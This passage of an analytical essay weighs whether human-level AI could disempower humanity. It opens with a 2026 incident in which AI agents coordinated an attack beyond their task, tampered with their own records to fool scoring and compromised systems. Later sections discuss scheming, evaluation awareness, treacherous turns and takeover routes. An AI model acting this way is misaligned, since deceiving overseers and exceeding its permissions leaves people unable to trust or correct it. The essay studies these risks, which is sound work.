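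That is only partly reassuring. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did. Agents seldom seemed interested in deceiving people, although some tampered with records of their own actions to fool the scoring program.

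The investigation ran into a problem Karnofsky had raised, that people may have to rely on AIs to watch other AIs. The three investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had.

The incident is weaker evidence about whether AIs could survive a shutdown. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining attackers the next day. But those agents had not been preparing to resist a shutdown. OpenAI has also said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, so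 the behaviour lasted well beyond the week of the attack.

Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, judged the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that developers had reported six months earlier. She thought that within another six months, the most advanced agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. In her scenario, that group recruits later, more capable models and gradually takes control of the company. Her estimate deserves attention because she helped examine the evidence, but it is a personal judgement with no agreed scale. Because her scenario relies on more capable successors, it doesn't show that human-level AIs could win by numbers alone.

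A commenter on her post doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, and thought the agents might just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks and found communication useful. This explains most of the attack, but it fits less well with the agents that gave up their own chances for others. Many of those agents believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose, and one OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations. A rebellion against humanity would require much more of them, because they would have to keep cooperating after their tests were over, when they no longer had the same problem to solve.

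## Which other takeover premises hold for human-level AI?

Even if Karnofsky is right that enough human-level AIs could defeat humanity, a takeover would still require them to want power, hide that from the people testing them, and win permanently. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines these conditions without assuming a superintelligence, a sudden jump in capability or a single dominant AI, so it is a good place to look for the parts of Bostrom's case that still hold at lower levels of ability.

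### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They plan, using a model of the world to choose actions to achieve their objectives. And they have strategic awareness, meaning they can predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if they got more computing power or tried to stop people from switching them off. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board.

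He calls these "APS systems" (advanced, planning, strategically aware) and argues from six premises to an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all the premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
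| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% |
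| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The whole calculation is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith rounds this to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reported that he chose his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he then adjusted to about 4%. Their agreement is weak evidence, because both men work in a field that attracts people who already worry about AI. A reader who thinks APS systems are possible today can replace Carlsmith's 65% for that premise with 100%, which raises his total to about 8%.

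The fifth premise is that harmful incidents would lead to permanent disempowerment. A trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate that Carlsmith cites, and humanity did not lose control of its future. He still gives the fifth premise a 40% probability, because a world that had let AI do so much damage would probably have failed to fix some deeper problem. If safe systems were still much harder to build, and people still had strong reasons to deploy unsafe ones, switching off one bad system would not prevent the next failure. Much of the support for the fifth premise therefore comes from the second and third.

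Carlsmith's 5% is an estimate of the risk from APS systems, which have to beat the best humans at something, a slightly higher standard than human-level AI. More importantly, his probabilities allow for systems far beyond that standard, and some of his reasons for worry depend on this. For example, he expects people to struggle to predict an agent "much more cognitively sophisticated than humans". Since the 5% isn't an estimate of the risk from human-level AI, we have to take Bostrom's premises one at a time to find out what such AI could do.

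### Orthogonality

Orthogonality survives unchanged, because it never depended on superintelligence. The evidence that matters is about the goals training actually produces.

A system doesn't need to be clever to learn a goal that nobody intended. Bales and colleagues describe an AI that developers rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, hoping it would learn to win. It learned instead to steer in circles, collecting points for as long as it could. Another system learned to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and collected shields to protect itself. When researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields. These examples don't show that an unintended goal will be dangerous.

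Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that an AI's goals could be wrong and still be close enough. People disagree about values even after much reflection, so human values cover a range. If an AI's values fell within that range, having it in charge might be no worse than having some other human in charge. Grace also doubts Yudkowsky's claim that human values are "fragile". He supports it by imagining a future whose designer left out boredom, so that people might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose. An AI trained on many photographs of faces hardly ever makes such mistakes, and an AI that learned values from many examples might not either.

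The comparison is helpful, but nobody can yet inspect an AI and see its goals the way anyone can see that a face has no nose. Grace also allows for an important exception: if training produced an AI that only pretended to have the intended values, its real values could be almost anything.

Small errors in an AI's values matter less at human level. Employers routinely work with people whose values differ slightly from their own, and few of those people could reshape the world to fit their values.

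### Instrumental convergence

A human-level AI would still have reasons to seek money and computing power and to stay switched on, but it might not act on them if doing so meant giving up or risking too much.

Grace writes that she would like some good romance and that control of the universe would presumably help, but getting it would be so difficult and take so many resources that she never considers it. A superintelligence might be able to take over easily, but for a single human-level AI it would be about as hard as it is for a person. Suppose such an AI thinks a rebellion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and that it would lose everything if it failed. Rebelling makes sense only if success is worth more than a thousand times as much to it as continuing to behave well. An AI that wanted to prove theorems would have a reason to get more computers, but hardly any reason to fight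 an army for them.

An AI with very ambitious goals might attempt a takeover despite the risk of failure, and more AIs would try if the odds were better. Karnofsky's numbers matter because an AI that expected millions of others to join in would have a much better chance of succeeding.

Grace also thinks AI systems may not pursue their goals as relentlessly as the argument requires. She imagines a robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It could reliably tidy a house without ever looking for new ways to make houses tidier. Employers similarly often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success by surprising methods. A short time horizon can also limit how far a system pursues its goal. For example, a chess player who cares only about winning the current timed game has no reason to spend it raising money for better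 training.

Carlsmith agrees that some useful AI may not need to plan, and his 80% for incentives allows for this. But he expects planning to be necessary or very helpful for many of the tasks people want AI to do. The drop-in remote worker supports his view, since an agent that can finish a big project by working alone for weeks must keep track of a goal for weeks. A goal that lasts for weeks still wouldn't justify decades of scheming, so Grace's doubt about time seems to me stronger than the one she bases on a reflex robot. AI companies aren't trying to build that kind of robot.

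Grace objects that the argument also applies to corporations. They pursue goals that differ somewhat from humanity's, can do things that no individual can, and seek power, yet people don't generally consider them an existential threat. The comparison suits human-level AI especially well because a corporation is a large group of human-level minds. One could reply that those minds belong to people, who need air and food, care about their families and sometimes report their employers to the police. Grace accepts that such differences may matter, but then the argument about AI has to include them. A company staffed by copies of one AI would lack those restraints unless training supplied them.

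So instrumental convergence holds for human-level AI in a weaker form. Such an AI has reasons to acquire useful things and to avoid being replaced, but trying to take over makes sense for it only if it has a decent chance of winning.

### The treacherous turn

In July 2022, Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* that companies could produce a deceptive AI by training it in the ordinary way. She imagined a company that trains one large model on many kinds of tasks, including writing software, playing games and making forecasts, and improves it with human feedback. The model becomes good enough to do scientific research. The company is racing its competitors, so it fixes only the safety problems it can see.

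Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The model learns how its training works and what the people rating it like, because this knowledge helps it get better ratings.
2. The raters make mistakes. A model that hides a flaw in its experiment may get a higher rating than one that admits it.
3. Training therefore rewards the model for doing whatever gets a high rating, which usually means being helpful and occasionally means deceiving the raters.
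4. When the company catches a lie and penalises it, the model may learn to be honest. It may also learn to lie only when nobody will find out, which would look the same to the company.
5. The company deploys many copies to do research that people can't follow closely. At some point the copies can get more of what they want by taking control than by continuing to please people.

The early steps don't need superhuman ability. An employee can mislead an equally clever manager, because the employee knows things about the work that the manager hasn't checked. The last step needs much more, since the copies must be strong enough to win and people must have lost track of what the copies are doing.

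Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, which argues that disaster is likely by default if current methods lead directly to powerful enough AI and nobody takes specific countermeasures. He did not think this meant people were doomed. His *High-level hopes for AI alignment* explains the difficulty with Cotra's analogy of a child who inherits a company and has to choose an adult to run it, but can't tell a good candidate from one who is only saying the right things. If the AI is human-level, the person hiring is an adult too, and adults still make bad hires, but they make fewer and notice them sooner.

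A commenter on Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* suggested hard-coded limits on what a model can output as a simpler alternative to penalties. This might work for a list of forbidden commands, but not for a research paper with invented data, because the program enforcing the limits would have to detect that the data were false.

A treacherous turn also requires an AI to know when people are testing it, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats as a separate precondition. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, while the human baseline was 0.92. The model could often recognise a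 test even though people were better at it, so this part of the treacherous turn doesn't require superhuman ability.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, tried to train deception out of OpenAI's o3 model by teaching it to reason about written rules against deception before it acted. Across more than 180 artificial situations, its rate of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The team therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

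This fits a finding Amodei described in 2026, that a Claude model behaved worse when researchers made it believe nobody was evaluating it. In the Hugging Face attack, a few agents tampered with their own records, which adds only a little evidence of concealment.

Together these results are good evidence that an AI can behave better when it thinks someone is watching. None of them involves an AI that kept a plan secret for months while it waited to become strong enough. Keeping such a secret would be much harder for a human-level AI than for Bostrom's superintelligence. Its testers are as clever as it is. They can run the same model thousands of times with small changes, which is impossible with a human spy, and they need to catch only one lapse.

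Carlsmith raises the possibility that an AI that understands why power is useful will also understand why it would be bad to get caught. If AIs come to understand both at about the same time, testers may see few obvious failures, such as clumsy early lies, to learn from, even if AI improves gradually.

### No second attempt

Of the takeover premises, the claim that people get only one chance depends most on superintelligence. *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, calls that chance the "first critical try". Carlsmith's 2024 essay *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* ties the idea to the moment when AIs first gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity and so could disempower everyone if they tried. He separates cases where one AI could do this alone from cases that involve many AIs. One human-level AI could not do it alone, so until a very large number of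 them were in a position to act together, people could fail, survive and try again.

This is the basis of the strongest case against takeover by human-level AI. The case builds on Garfinkel's point that small failures would come before large ones. If an AI is skilled enough to try to steal money or copy itself, but not to get away with it, its developers have a record of exactly what it did. They can study it, test a fix on the same model and warn other companies. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes the researcher Sam Marks, who complains that talk of a first critical try "downplays the importance of trial-and-error with non-critical tries". Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, because they have practised in similar situations where mistakes matter less.

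Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a strategy for early AGI. Developers may not know how to give an AI the right goals, but they might still be able to notice that its goals are wrong and correct them, much as bumpers keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. How much time they have to do this matters a lot. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay about the danger of superintelligence, thought that three years of working with near-human AI before it became obviously superintelligent would make takeover look three times less likely. The figure is one person's guess, but more time probably does lower the risk.

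Carlsmith accepts much of this. He expects "warning shots", in which fairly weak systems lie, break out of test environments or take resources without permission. Companies might then recall products, and governments might pass laws or even agree to ban certain systems. People have held back from useful technologies before. Accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and nobody clones humans.

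But he thinks relying on warnings would be too optimistic, because noticing a problem doesn't solve it. Developers might teach their systems to avoid only the lies that people can detect. More capable systems would then make fewer visible mistakes, and everyone might conclude that the problem had gone away. Some companies or governments would also carry on despite the warnings. Similarly, people are still making climate change worse, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s.

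Carlsmith illustrates the temptation with a thought experiment in which scientists have made chimpanzees smarter than people. The chimps will design vaccines and win elections for anyone who gives them food and entertainment, but they would seize power if it got them more of either. Even if everyone knew the chimps might seize power, someone with a dying parent or a powerful enemy would want to use them.

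The reply that visible mistakes will become rarer mainly concerns what comes after human-level AI, since it depends on systems becoming better at avoiding detection. The reply about reckless users applies to AI at any level. It could explain why people don't correct a dangerous system, but it doesn't show that they no longer can.

### Checkpoints for intervention

Critics of arguments about AI risk often say that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the simplest version, "don't build one". The full argument is that before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons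 of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down, and that they could choose differently at each point.

Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. They reply that a superintelligence could make money in financial markets, shape public opinion, hack into military networks, and leave copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to shut it down. These replies are reasonable for superintelligence, but most of them rely on abilities far above human level. Banks and armies already defend against skilled human hackers, and many clever people compete to make money in financial markets. The checkpoints argument is therefore much stronger against human-level AI than against the superintelligence it was meant to address.

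One of their replies still applies. If AI becomes part of the power grid, the banks and the communication network, shutting it down could cause enormous disruption. This reply requires people to depend on AI, but the AI doesn't have to be cleverer than they are.

At the earliest checkpoint, developers may not recognise a dangerous system, because new abilities sometimes surprise them and they understand little about how their models work. They may also be unwilling to stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no leading company joined. I don't think we can infer much from this about how companies would respond to a serious attack by their own systems, because in 2023 they had seen no such attack.

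The argument also concludes only that people *can* prevent a catastrophe, but its supporters need to show that people would. Carlsmith's premises about incentives and competition are meant to explain why people might pass one checkpoint after another without stopping.

Grace offers a better reason to expect that people could still intervene. She compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American can do more because they live in a rich society with a huge stock of shared knowledge. A human-level AI could read much of that knowledge, but it would also need money, legal rights, a job and people's trust to use it. Its owner might keep everything it earned, and an employer who couldn't be sure of its motives might prefer a person with good software. As long as people control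 access to these things, they can intervene by taking them away.

People could also give human-level AI access that is hard to take back. An AI that works as a remote employee needs accounts, passwords and a degree of trust, and a company that had replaced most of its staff might find it very hard to withdraw them. Human-level AI could therefore become difficult to correct without winning a fight against it. But the loss of control would be permanent only if people couldn't regain it even after they had noticed the problem and decided to accept whatever fixing it required. The premises about motive and concealment don't show that this would happen.

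| Premise | Does it hold for human-level AI? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | Yes, unchanged | It shows that bad goals are possible, and training decides how likely they are |
| Instrumental convergence | In a weaker form | Useful resources are worth seeking, but a takeover attempt is worth the risk only with good odds, very ambitious goals or both |
| Treacherous turn: behaving well during tests | In a weaker form | Models can recognise some tests, but testers of equal ability have many chances to catch them |
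| Treacherous turn: winning afterwards | Not for a single AI | It requires superhuman ability or a very large coalition |
| No second attempt | Not for a single AI | It requires superhuman ability, a coalition strong enough to stop all later repairs, or people who have become unable to regain control |

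## Does AI that transforms the economy end human control for good?

People might lose the ability to correct AI by coming to depend on it, even if the AI is never hostile. This suggests a short argument for catastrophe: AI will transform the economy, nobody can undo a transformation that large, and so people will lose control for good. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, treat whether AI will transform society as a separate question from whether the change will help or harm people. The argument gets from transformation to harm by calling the change irreversible, a word that can mean at least three things.

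### What "irreversible" can mean

A technology can permanently change how people live. It can also make them permanently dependent on it, so that giving it up would be a disaster. Or it can permanently take away their power to stop it, replace it or change what it does.

Humanity as a whole kept the power to correct the changes that the agricultural and industrial revolutions brought. The agricultural revolution changed daily life for good and made people dependent on farming, because hunting and gathering could not feed today's population. But people who need farms can still plant different crops, ban a pesticide or divide up a landowner's estate. The industrial revolution created a looser dependence, since a city that needs electricity can get it from coal, dams or sunlight. People who relied on factories passed laws against child labour in them, and countries full of cars banned leaded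 petrol.

Karnofsky modelled transformative AI on the agricultural and industrial revolutions. AI with comparable effects would change life permanently, and people might well come to depend on it, but his definition does not imply that they would lose the power to correct it.

Some groups did lose control of their futures because others had a new technology and used it against them. Farmers displaced many hunter-gatherers, and industrial empires conquered peoples who had no factories. Humanity as a whole could lose control in the same way, but only if AI systems, or the people who command them, acted as the empires did. The short argument gives no reason to expect that.

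### The clause that Karnofsky's definition lacks

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if all of them agreed to try. They note that the first condition roughly matches Karnofsky's transformative AI, so prepotent AI is roughly transformative AI that people could not stop or reverse.

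Carlsmith correctly remarks that AI able to disempower everyone would count as transformative, but AI could also be transformative without having that ability.

Critch and Krueger also put the stages in order. After people deploy transformative AI, a huge change follows, but they may still be able to stop or reverse it. Once the AI is prepotent, they can't, though they may still be able to channel its effects. If those effects make the Earth unsurvivable, people can no longer prevent their own extinction. A system already in use can move from one stage to the next without changing, because people may become weaker. For example, a war could destroy the resources they would have used to control the AI. Testing an AI before release would not rule out such a shift.

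Prepotence is a strict condition because it requires that people couldn't stop the AI even if they all agreed to. If everyone wanted to stop an AI but governments spent fifty years arguing about who should go first, the AI would not be prepotent. Critch and Krueger accept that humanity could go extinct this way, despite having a chance to save itself at every point. But their condition is also too weak to establish loss of control, because people who can't stop a technology but can always redirect it still have some control over their future. They lose control irreversibly only if they can do neither.

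Critch and Krueger list three abilities, any of which might make an AI unstoppable: doing better research than all the world's top scientists and engineers together, copying itself faster than people can respond, or persuading whole nations to hand over their resources. They point out that a virus can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than it, because the virus only has to get past the immune system. So an AI could be unstoppable without being a superintelligence. But outdoing all the top scientists combined is far more than Karnofsky's science clause requires.

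Critch and Krueger expect a "prepotent" AI, one that transforms the world and that people can't stop, to be deadly by default. People need oxygen, liquid water and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. A large change that nobody could halt would probably remove one of the conditions people need eventually. They compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. The comparison is less persuasive for an AI that people have designed and trained, since it isn't picked at random, and they allow that enough care might keep the changes within safe limits.

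### Christiano's two failures

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways people could lose control after AI has spread through the economy. One arises because AI learns best when success is easy to measure. An AI can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, because someone can count the votes. It is much harder to score how well an AI helps Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants.

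Christiano expects AI to widen this gap. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might suppress them. Investors might own ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is doing good. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures.

The loss of human control becomes permanent when the world grows too complicated for people to work out how to fix its problems. They hand that job to AI as well, and this AI also pursues something easy to measure. Millions of systems then oppose any large reform because it threatens their targets, and a country that restrains its AI falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano thinks people may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they really will be getting richer for a time.

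This does add to the idea of transformation, but it depends on AI that reasons and persuades much better than people do, and on the systems having roughly the same goals. A newspaper's AI could attract readers by exposing false crime figures, which would work against the police force's AI. But it could also attract them by inventing a scandal, so competition between systems would not reliably bring out the truth.

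The other failure Christiano describes involves AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training, because doing its job well is a good way to gain influence. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Instrumental convergence makes them more likely, but training changes systems gradually, and an early, clumsy attempt to gain influence might score so badly that training would remove the tendency.

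If these systems do become common, they behave well until people could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack breaks a few of them, and the disruption causes others to fail. People usually rebuild after disasters, but this loss is permanent because the systems are powerful and too sophisticated for people to remove.

Humans could also lose control quietly. For example, a general might give an order and find that the automated army does not carry it out. He could try to respond, but his response would also depend on automated systems.

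This is a treacherous turn by many AIs at once, so the limits on concealment by human-level AI apply here too. Christiano says people can suppress influence-seeking systems only while they have some advantage in understanding them. To suppress AI more sophisticated than themselves, people would have to rely on other AI, which might also seek influence. He adds that people who were good at fixing small failures might never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the larger danger.

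### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control even if no AI plots or seeks influence. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people's work to function, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. AI that did this work instead would weaken both kinds of influence.

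Most people can buy things because they earn wages. US consumer spending is about 70% of national output, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. If AI took over the work, workers would lose much of that pay. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster competitors. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make AI more necessary.

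People might still become richer in absolute terms. Suppose they receive all the income at the start, and their income then doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. They now receive 2% of the total, and companies have little reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". The worse case is "absolute disempowerment", in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford food.

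Owning shares might not protect people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that wealth may not be enough to keep control. But the aristocrats lost to other people who wanted power, so it doesn't show that an economy can take control by itself.

The economic loss becomes permanent when the economy no longer depends on anything people could withhold. Five years earlier, Critch and Krueger had described how this might happen. In their scenario, automated companies take over finance and manufacturing, then mining, oil drilling and forestry, and trade mainly with one another. Once they can maintain and expand an economy without people, strikes and boycotts achieve nothing. But an AI that could do half the world's work, measured by wages, might still need human electricians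 and miners, so an economy that needs no people is a much more demanding milestone than Karnofsky's.

Culture has a similar safeguard, because ideas need people to spread them. A sect that told all its members to starve would soon die out. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harmed. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote about it online, their writing entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The damage was small, and people responded to the problem: companies now usually adjust their models to prevent it. The loss of human control would be permanent only if AI had changed people's beliefs so thoroughly that they no longer wanted to correct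 anything.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that no longer needed its citizens' money, labour or obedience could ignore them with few consequences for itself. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments that rely on taxes from AI companies. Norway has remained a democracy while earning a great deal from oil, although it had strong institutions before the oil and still taxes its citizens. AI might also draft and interpret laws too complicated for anyone to follow without AI.

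Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another often just moves the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that doesn't need them. If it protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. AI companies can also spend their profits on lobbying. So people lose control permanently when every remaining way to correct an institution depends on another institution that no longer needs them.

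This explains lasting powerlessness better than transformation alone does, but living on state payments doesn't have to make people weak. Pensioners in many countries live on state payments, and politicians are afraid to offend them. A good reply is that politicians fear pensioners only because soldiers and officials would enforce the result if pensioners voted them out. Much of the argument therefore depends on who would enforce an unwelcome election result.

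Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict and organised resistance. He notes that customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who expected AI to replace them might organise while their employers still needed them.

Jedlička is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss reforms at length and say that people can still intervene. But he is right that they don't show that resistance would come too late. A general strike could force a government to change course in the early years of automation, even if the same strike might disrupt nothing thirty years later. Jedlička doesn't rule out a bad outcome either, because he thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe social disruption.

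### Seizure of power by a small group

A few people might also use AI to take control from everyone else, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in 2025. Like Amodei's dictator with a country of geniuses, such a group could do this with AI that obeys it. Solving the problem of AI goals would therefore not remove the danger and might make it worse.

The most important mechanism, which Kulveit and colleagues explain in their discussion of states, is the automation of the army and the police. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff these forces, and those people can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, overthrow the ruler, or stand aside while someone else does. Automation would remove this check. AI surveillance might also let a government predict protests and stop them before they grew large enough to matter.

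The loss of control becomes permanent when the ruler no longer depends on anyone who could stop them by refusing to cooperate, and everyone else is watched too closely to organise. Power would also have to pass to a successor when the ruler died. Human dictatorships often break down at that point because generals and officials back different candidates. An automated army instructed to obey a named heir would not split this way, provided its instructions were clear and nobody could alter them.

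This route works with much less capable AI than Christiano's does. Soldiers and police officers aren't superhuman, so machines that replace them don't have to be either. But the conclusion is different, because the rulers can still correct the AI. Most people would have lost control of their future to a few others, which would be terrible, but humanity as a whole would lose control to AI only if the rulers later lost control of it too.

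### Slow diffusion and continued control

In *AI as normal technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI will escape human control. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so they accept that AI may transform the world. But they expect this to take decades, because a better AI method has no economic effect until someone builds a product with it and organisations learn to use that product.

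Electrification is their main historical example of slow adoption. Factories gained little productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Safety concerns slow adoption further. One company's tool for detecting sepsis did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer. Although 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

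The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in 2025 that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users of AI, when the boldest will determine the pace of change. Hospitals may be slow to install a sepsis tool, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also argues that the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armies. A company that uses AI to improve its own AI doesn't have to wait for every factory to be redesigned. This is a strong reply about speed, but it doesn't show that people are giving up control, since a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision.

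How fast AI spreads doesn't determine whether humans lose control permanently. Electrification was slow, but people still came to depend on it, and gradual disempowerment could also take decades. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues against Narayanan and Kapoor that AI may differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. Slow diffusion gives people more time to correct mistakes, but this helps only if they remain able to correct them.

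Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make a more relevant argument when they predict that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. Auditors would test systems before and during use, and people monitoring the systems would step in when one behaved unexpectedly. After automated trading apparently contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. If people did most of this work, they would keep some of the economic leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. But the prediction could fail in a competitive market, because a firm that let AI supervise AI might work faster and have lower costs.

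The AI Futures Project agrees that auditing and monitoring suit AI of roughly human ability, and that they might even work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and had few goals of its own, but it doubts that AI will stay that way. It compares ordinary computer security with counter-espionage. A good password will stop a common thief, but an intelligence agency also has to know whether its own staff are loyal, because a hostile state can get around almost any technical precaution. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether people could control human-level AI than about how long AI would remain at that level. This is some evidence against inferring permanent loss of control from economic transformation alone, since even the writers most worried about this outcome expect it from AI far more capable than people.

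### A country that can change its mind

In a hypothetical country, AI does 80% of the paid work and the economy produces $5 trillion a year. Without AI, people could produce $1 trillion a year, and food, housing and medical care for everyone cost $600 billion. Soldiers, police officers and judges are still human. Several companies supply the AI, and their engineers can retrain it or switch it off.

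Even after AI has transformed an economy on a very large scale, people can keep the power to correct it. Suppose voters learn that the AI handling disability claims has been rejecting valid ones to meet a spending target. They elect a party that promises to remove it, and human clerks take over, though they are slower and cost more. The voters could even ban all AI and survive, though they would lose four fifths of their income.

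Suppose that after thirty years people have forgotten how to run hospitals and power stations without AI. Critch and Krueger call this "enfeeblement" and suggest tracking skills such as numeracy and attention span to catch it early. The country could now produce only $400 billion without AI, so banning it completely would kill people. The dependence might last forever, but the voters can still replace one company's system with another's, or spend twenty years training doctors and engineers.

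A rival country might start with an economy of the same size, place no limits on AI, and grow by 10% a year, while restrictions hold the first country to 2%. After ten years the rival's economy would be more than twice as large. Voters in the first country may decide that they must lift the restrictions, and if the rival is likely to invade, they may be right. But the two countries could still agree to slow down together, so humanity as a whole would not have lost the power to change course.

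If AI also wrote most of the news, compiled the official figures and hid the rejected claims, voters could still remove it but would no longer know that they should. They could find out from one leaked file, or from enough rejected claimants talking to their neighbours. If AI controlled every private conversation as well, they might not find out.

Suppose machines that obey only the president then replace the soldiers and police. The voters find out about the claims and vote the president out, but the president refuses to leave and nobody can enforce the result. The machines still need spare parts and electricity. Miners, electricians and chip engineers can stop work, and if they hold out long enough, the president's army will break down.

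In the final case, machines do the mining, make the chips and repair the power lines. A strike no longer threatens the president, and voters cannot reverse course. Only the president can still correct the AI, and nobody can if the machines stop obeying the president too.

The self-sufficient machines would not have produced this result without the automated army. If the mines and chip factories ran without people but still obeyed the courts, and human soldiers were willing to remove a president who had lost an election, voters could order the factories to stop.

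## Can AI be dangerous before it transforms the economy?

AI could cause a catastrophe in a country whose economy still looked ordinary. A country could also hand most of its work to AI and keep the power to correct it. A superintelligence that nobody was using would not affect any employment or growth figure. A milestone defined by economic impact, such as transformative AI, therefore gives warning only if the impact comes before the danger. Impact is often slow for reasons unrelated to danger: firms have to find a use for a system, regulators have to allow it, and investors have to pay for enough chips to run it widely. An attack may need only one system and one person willing to misuse it, or one system that acts on its own.

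### OpenAI's Critical rating

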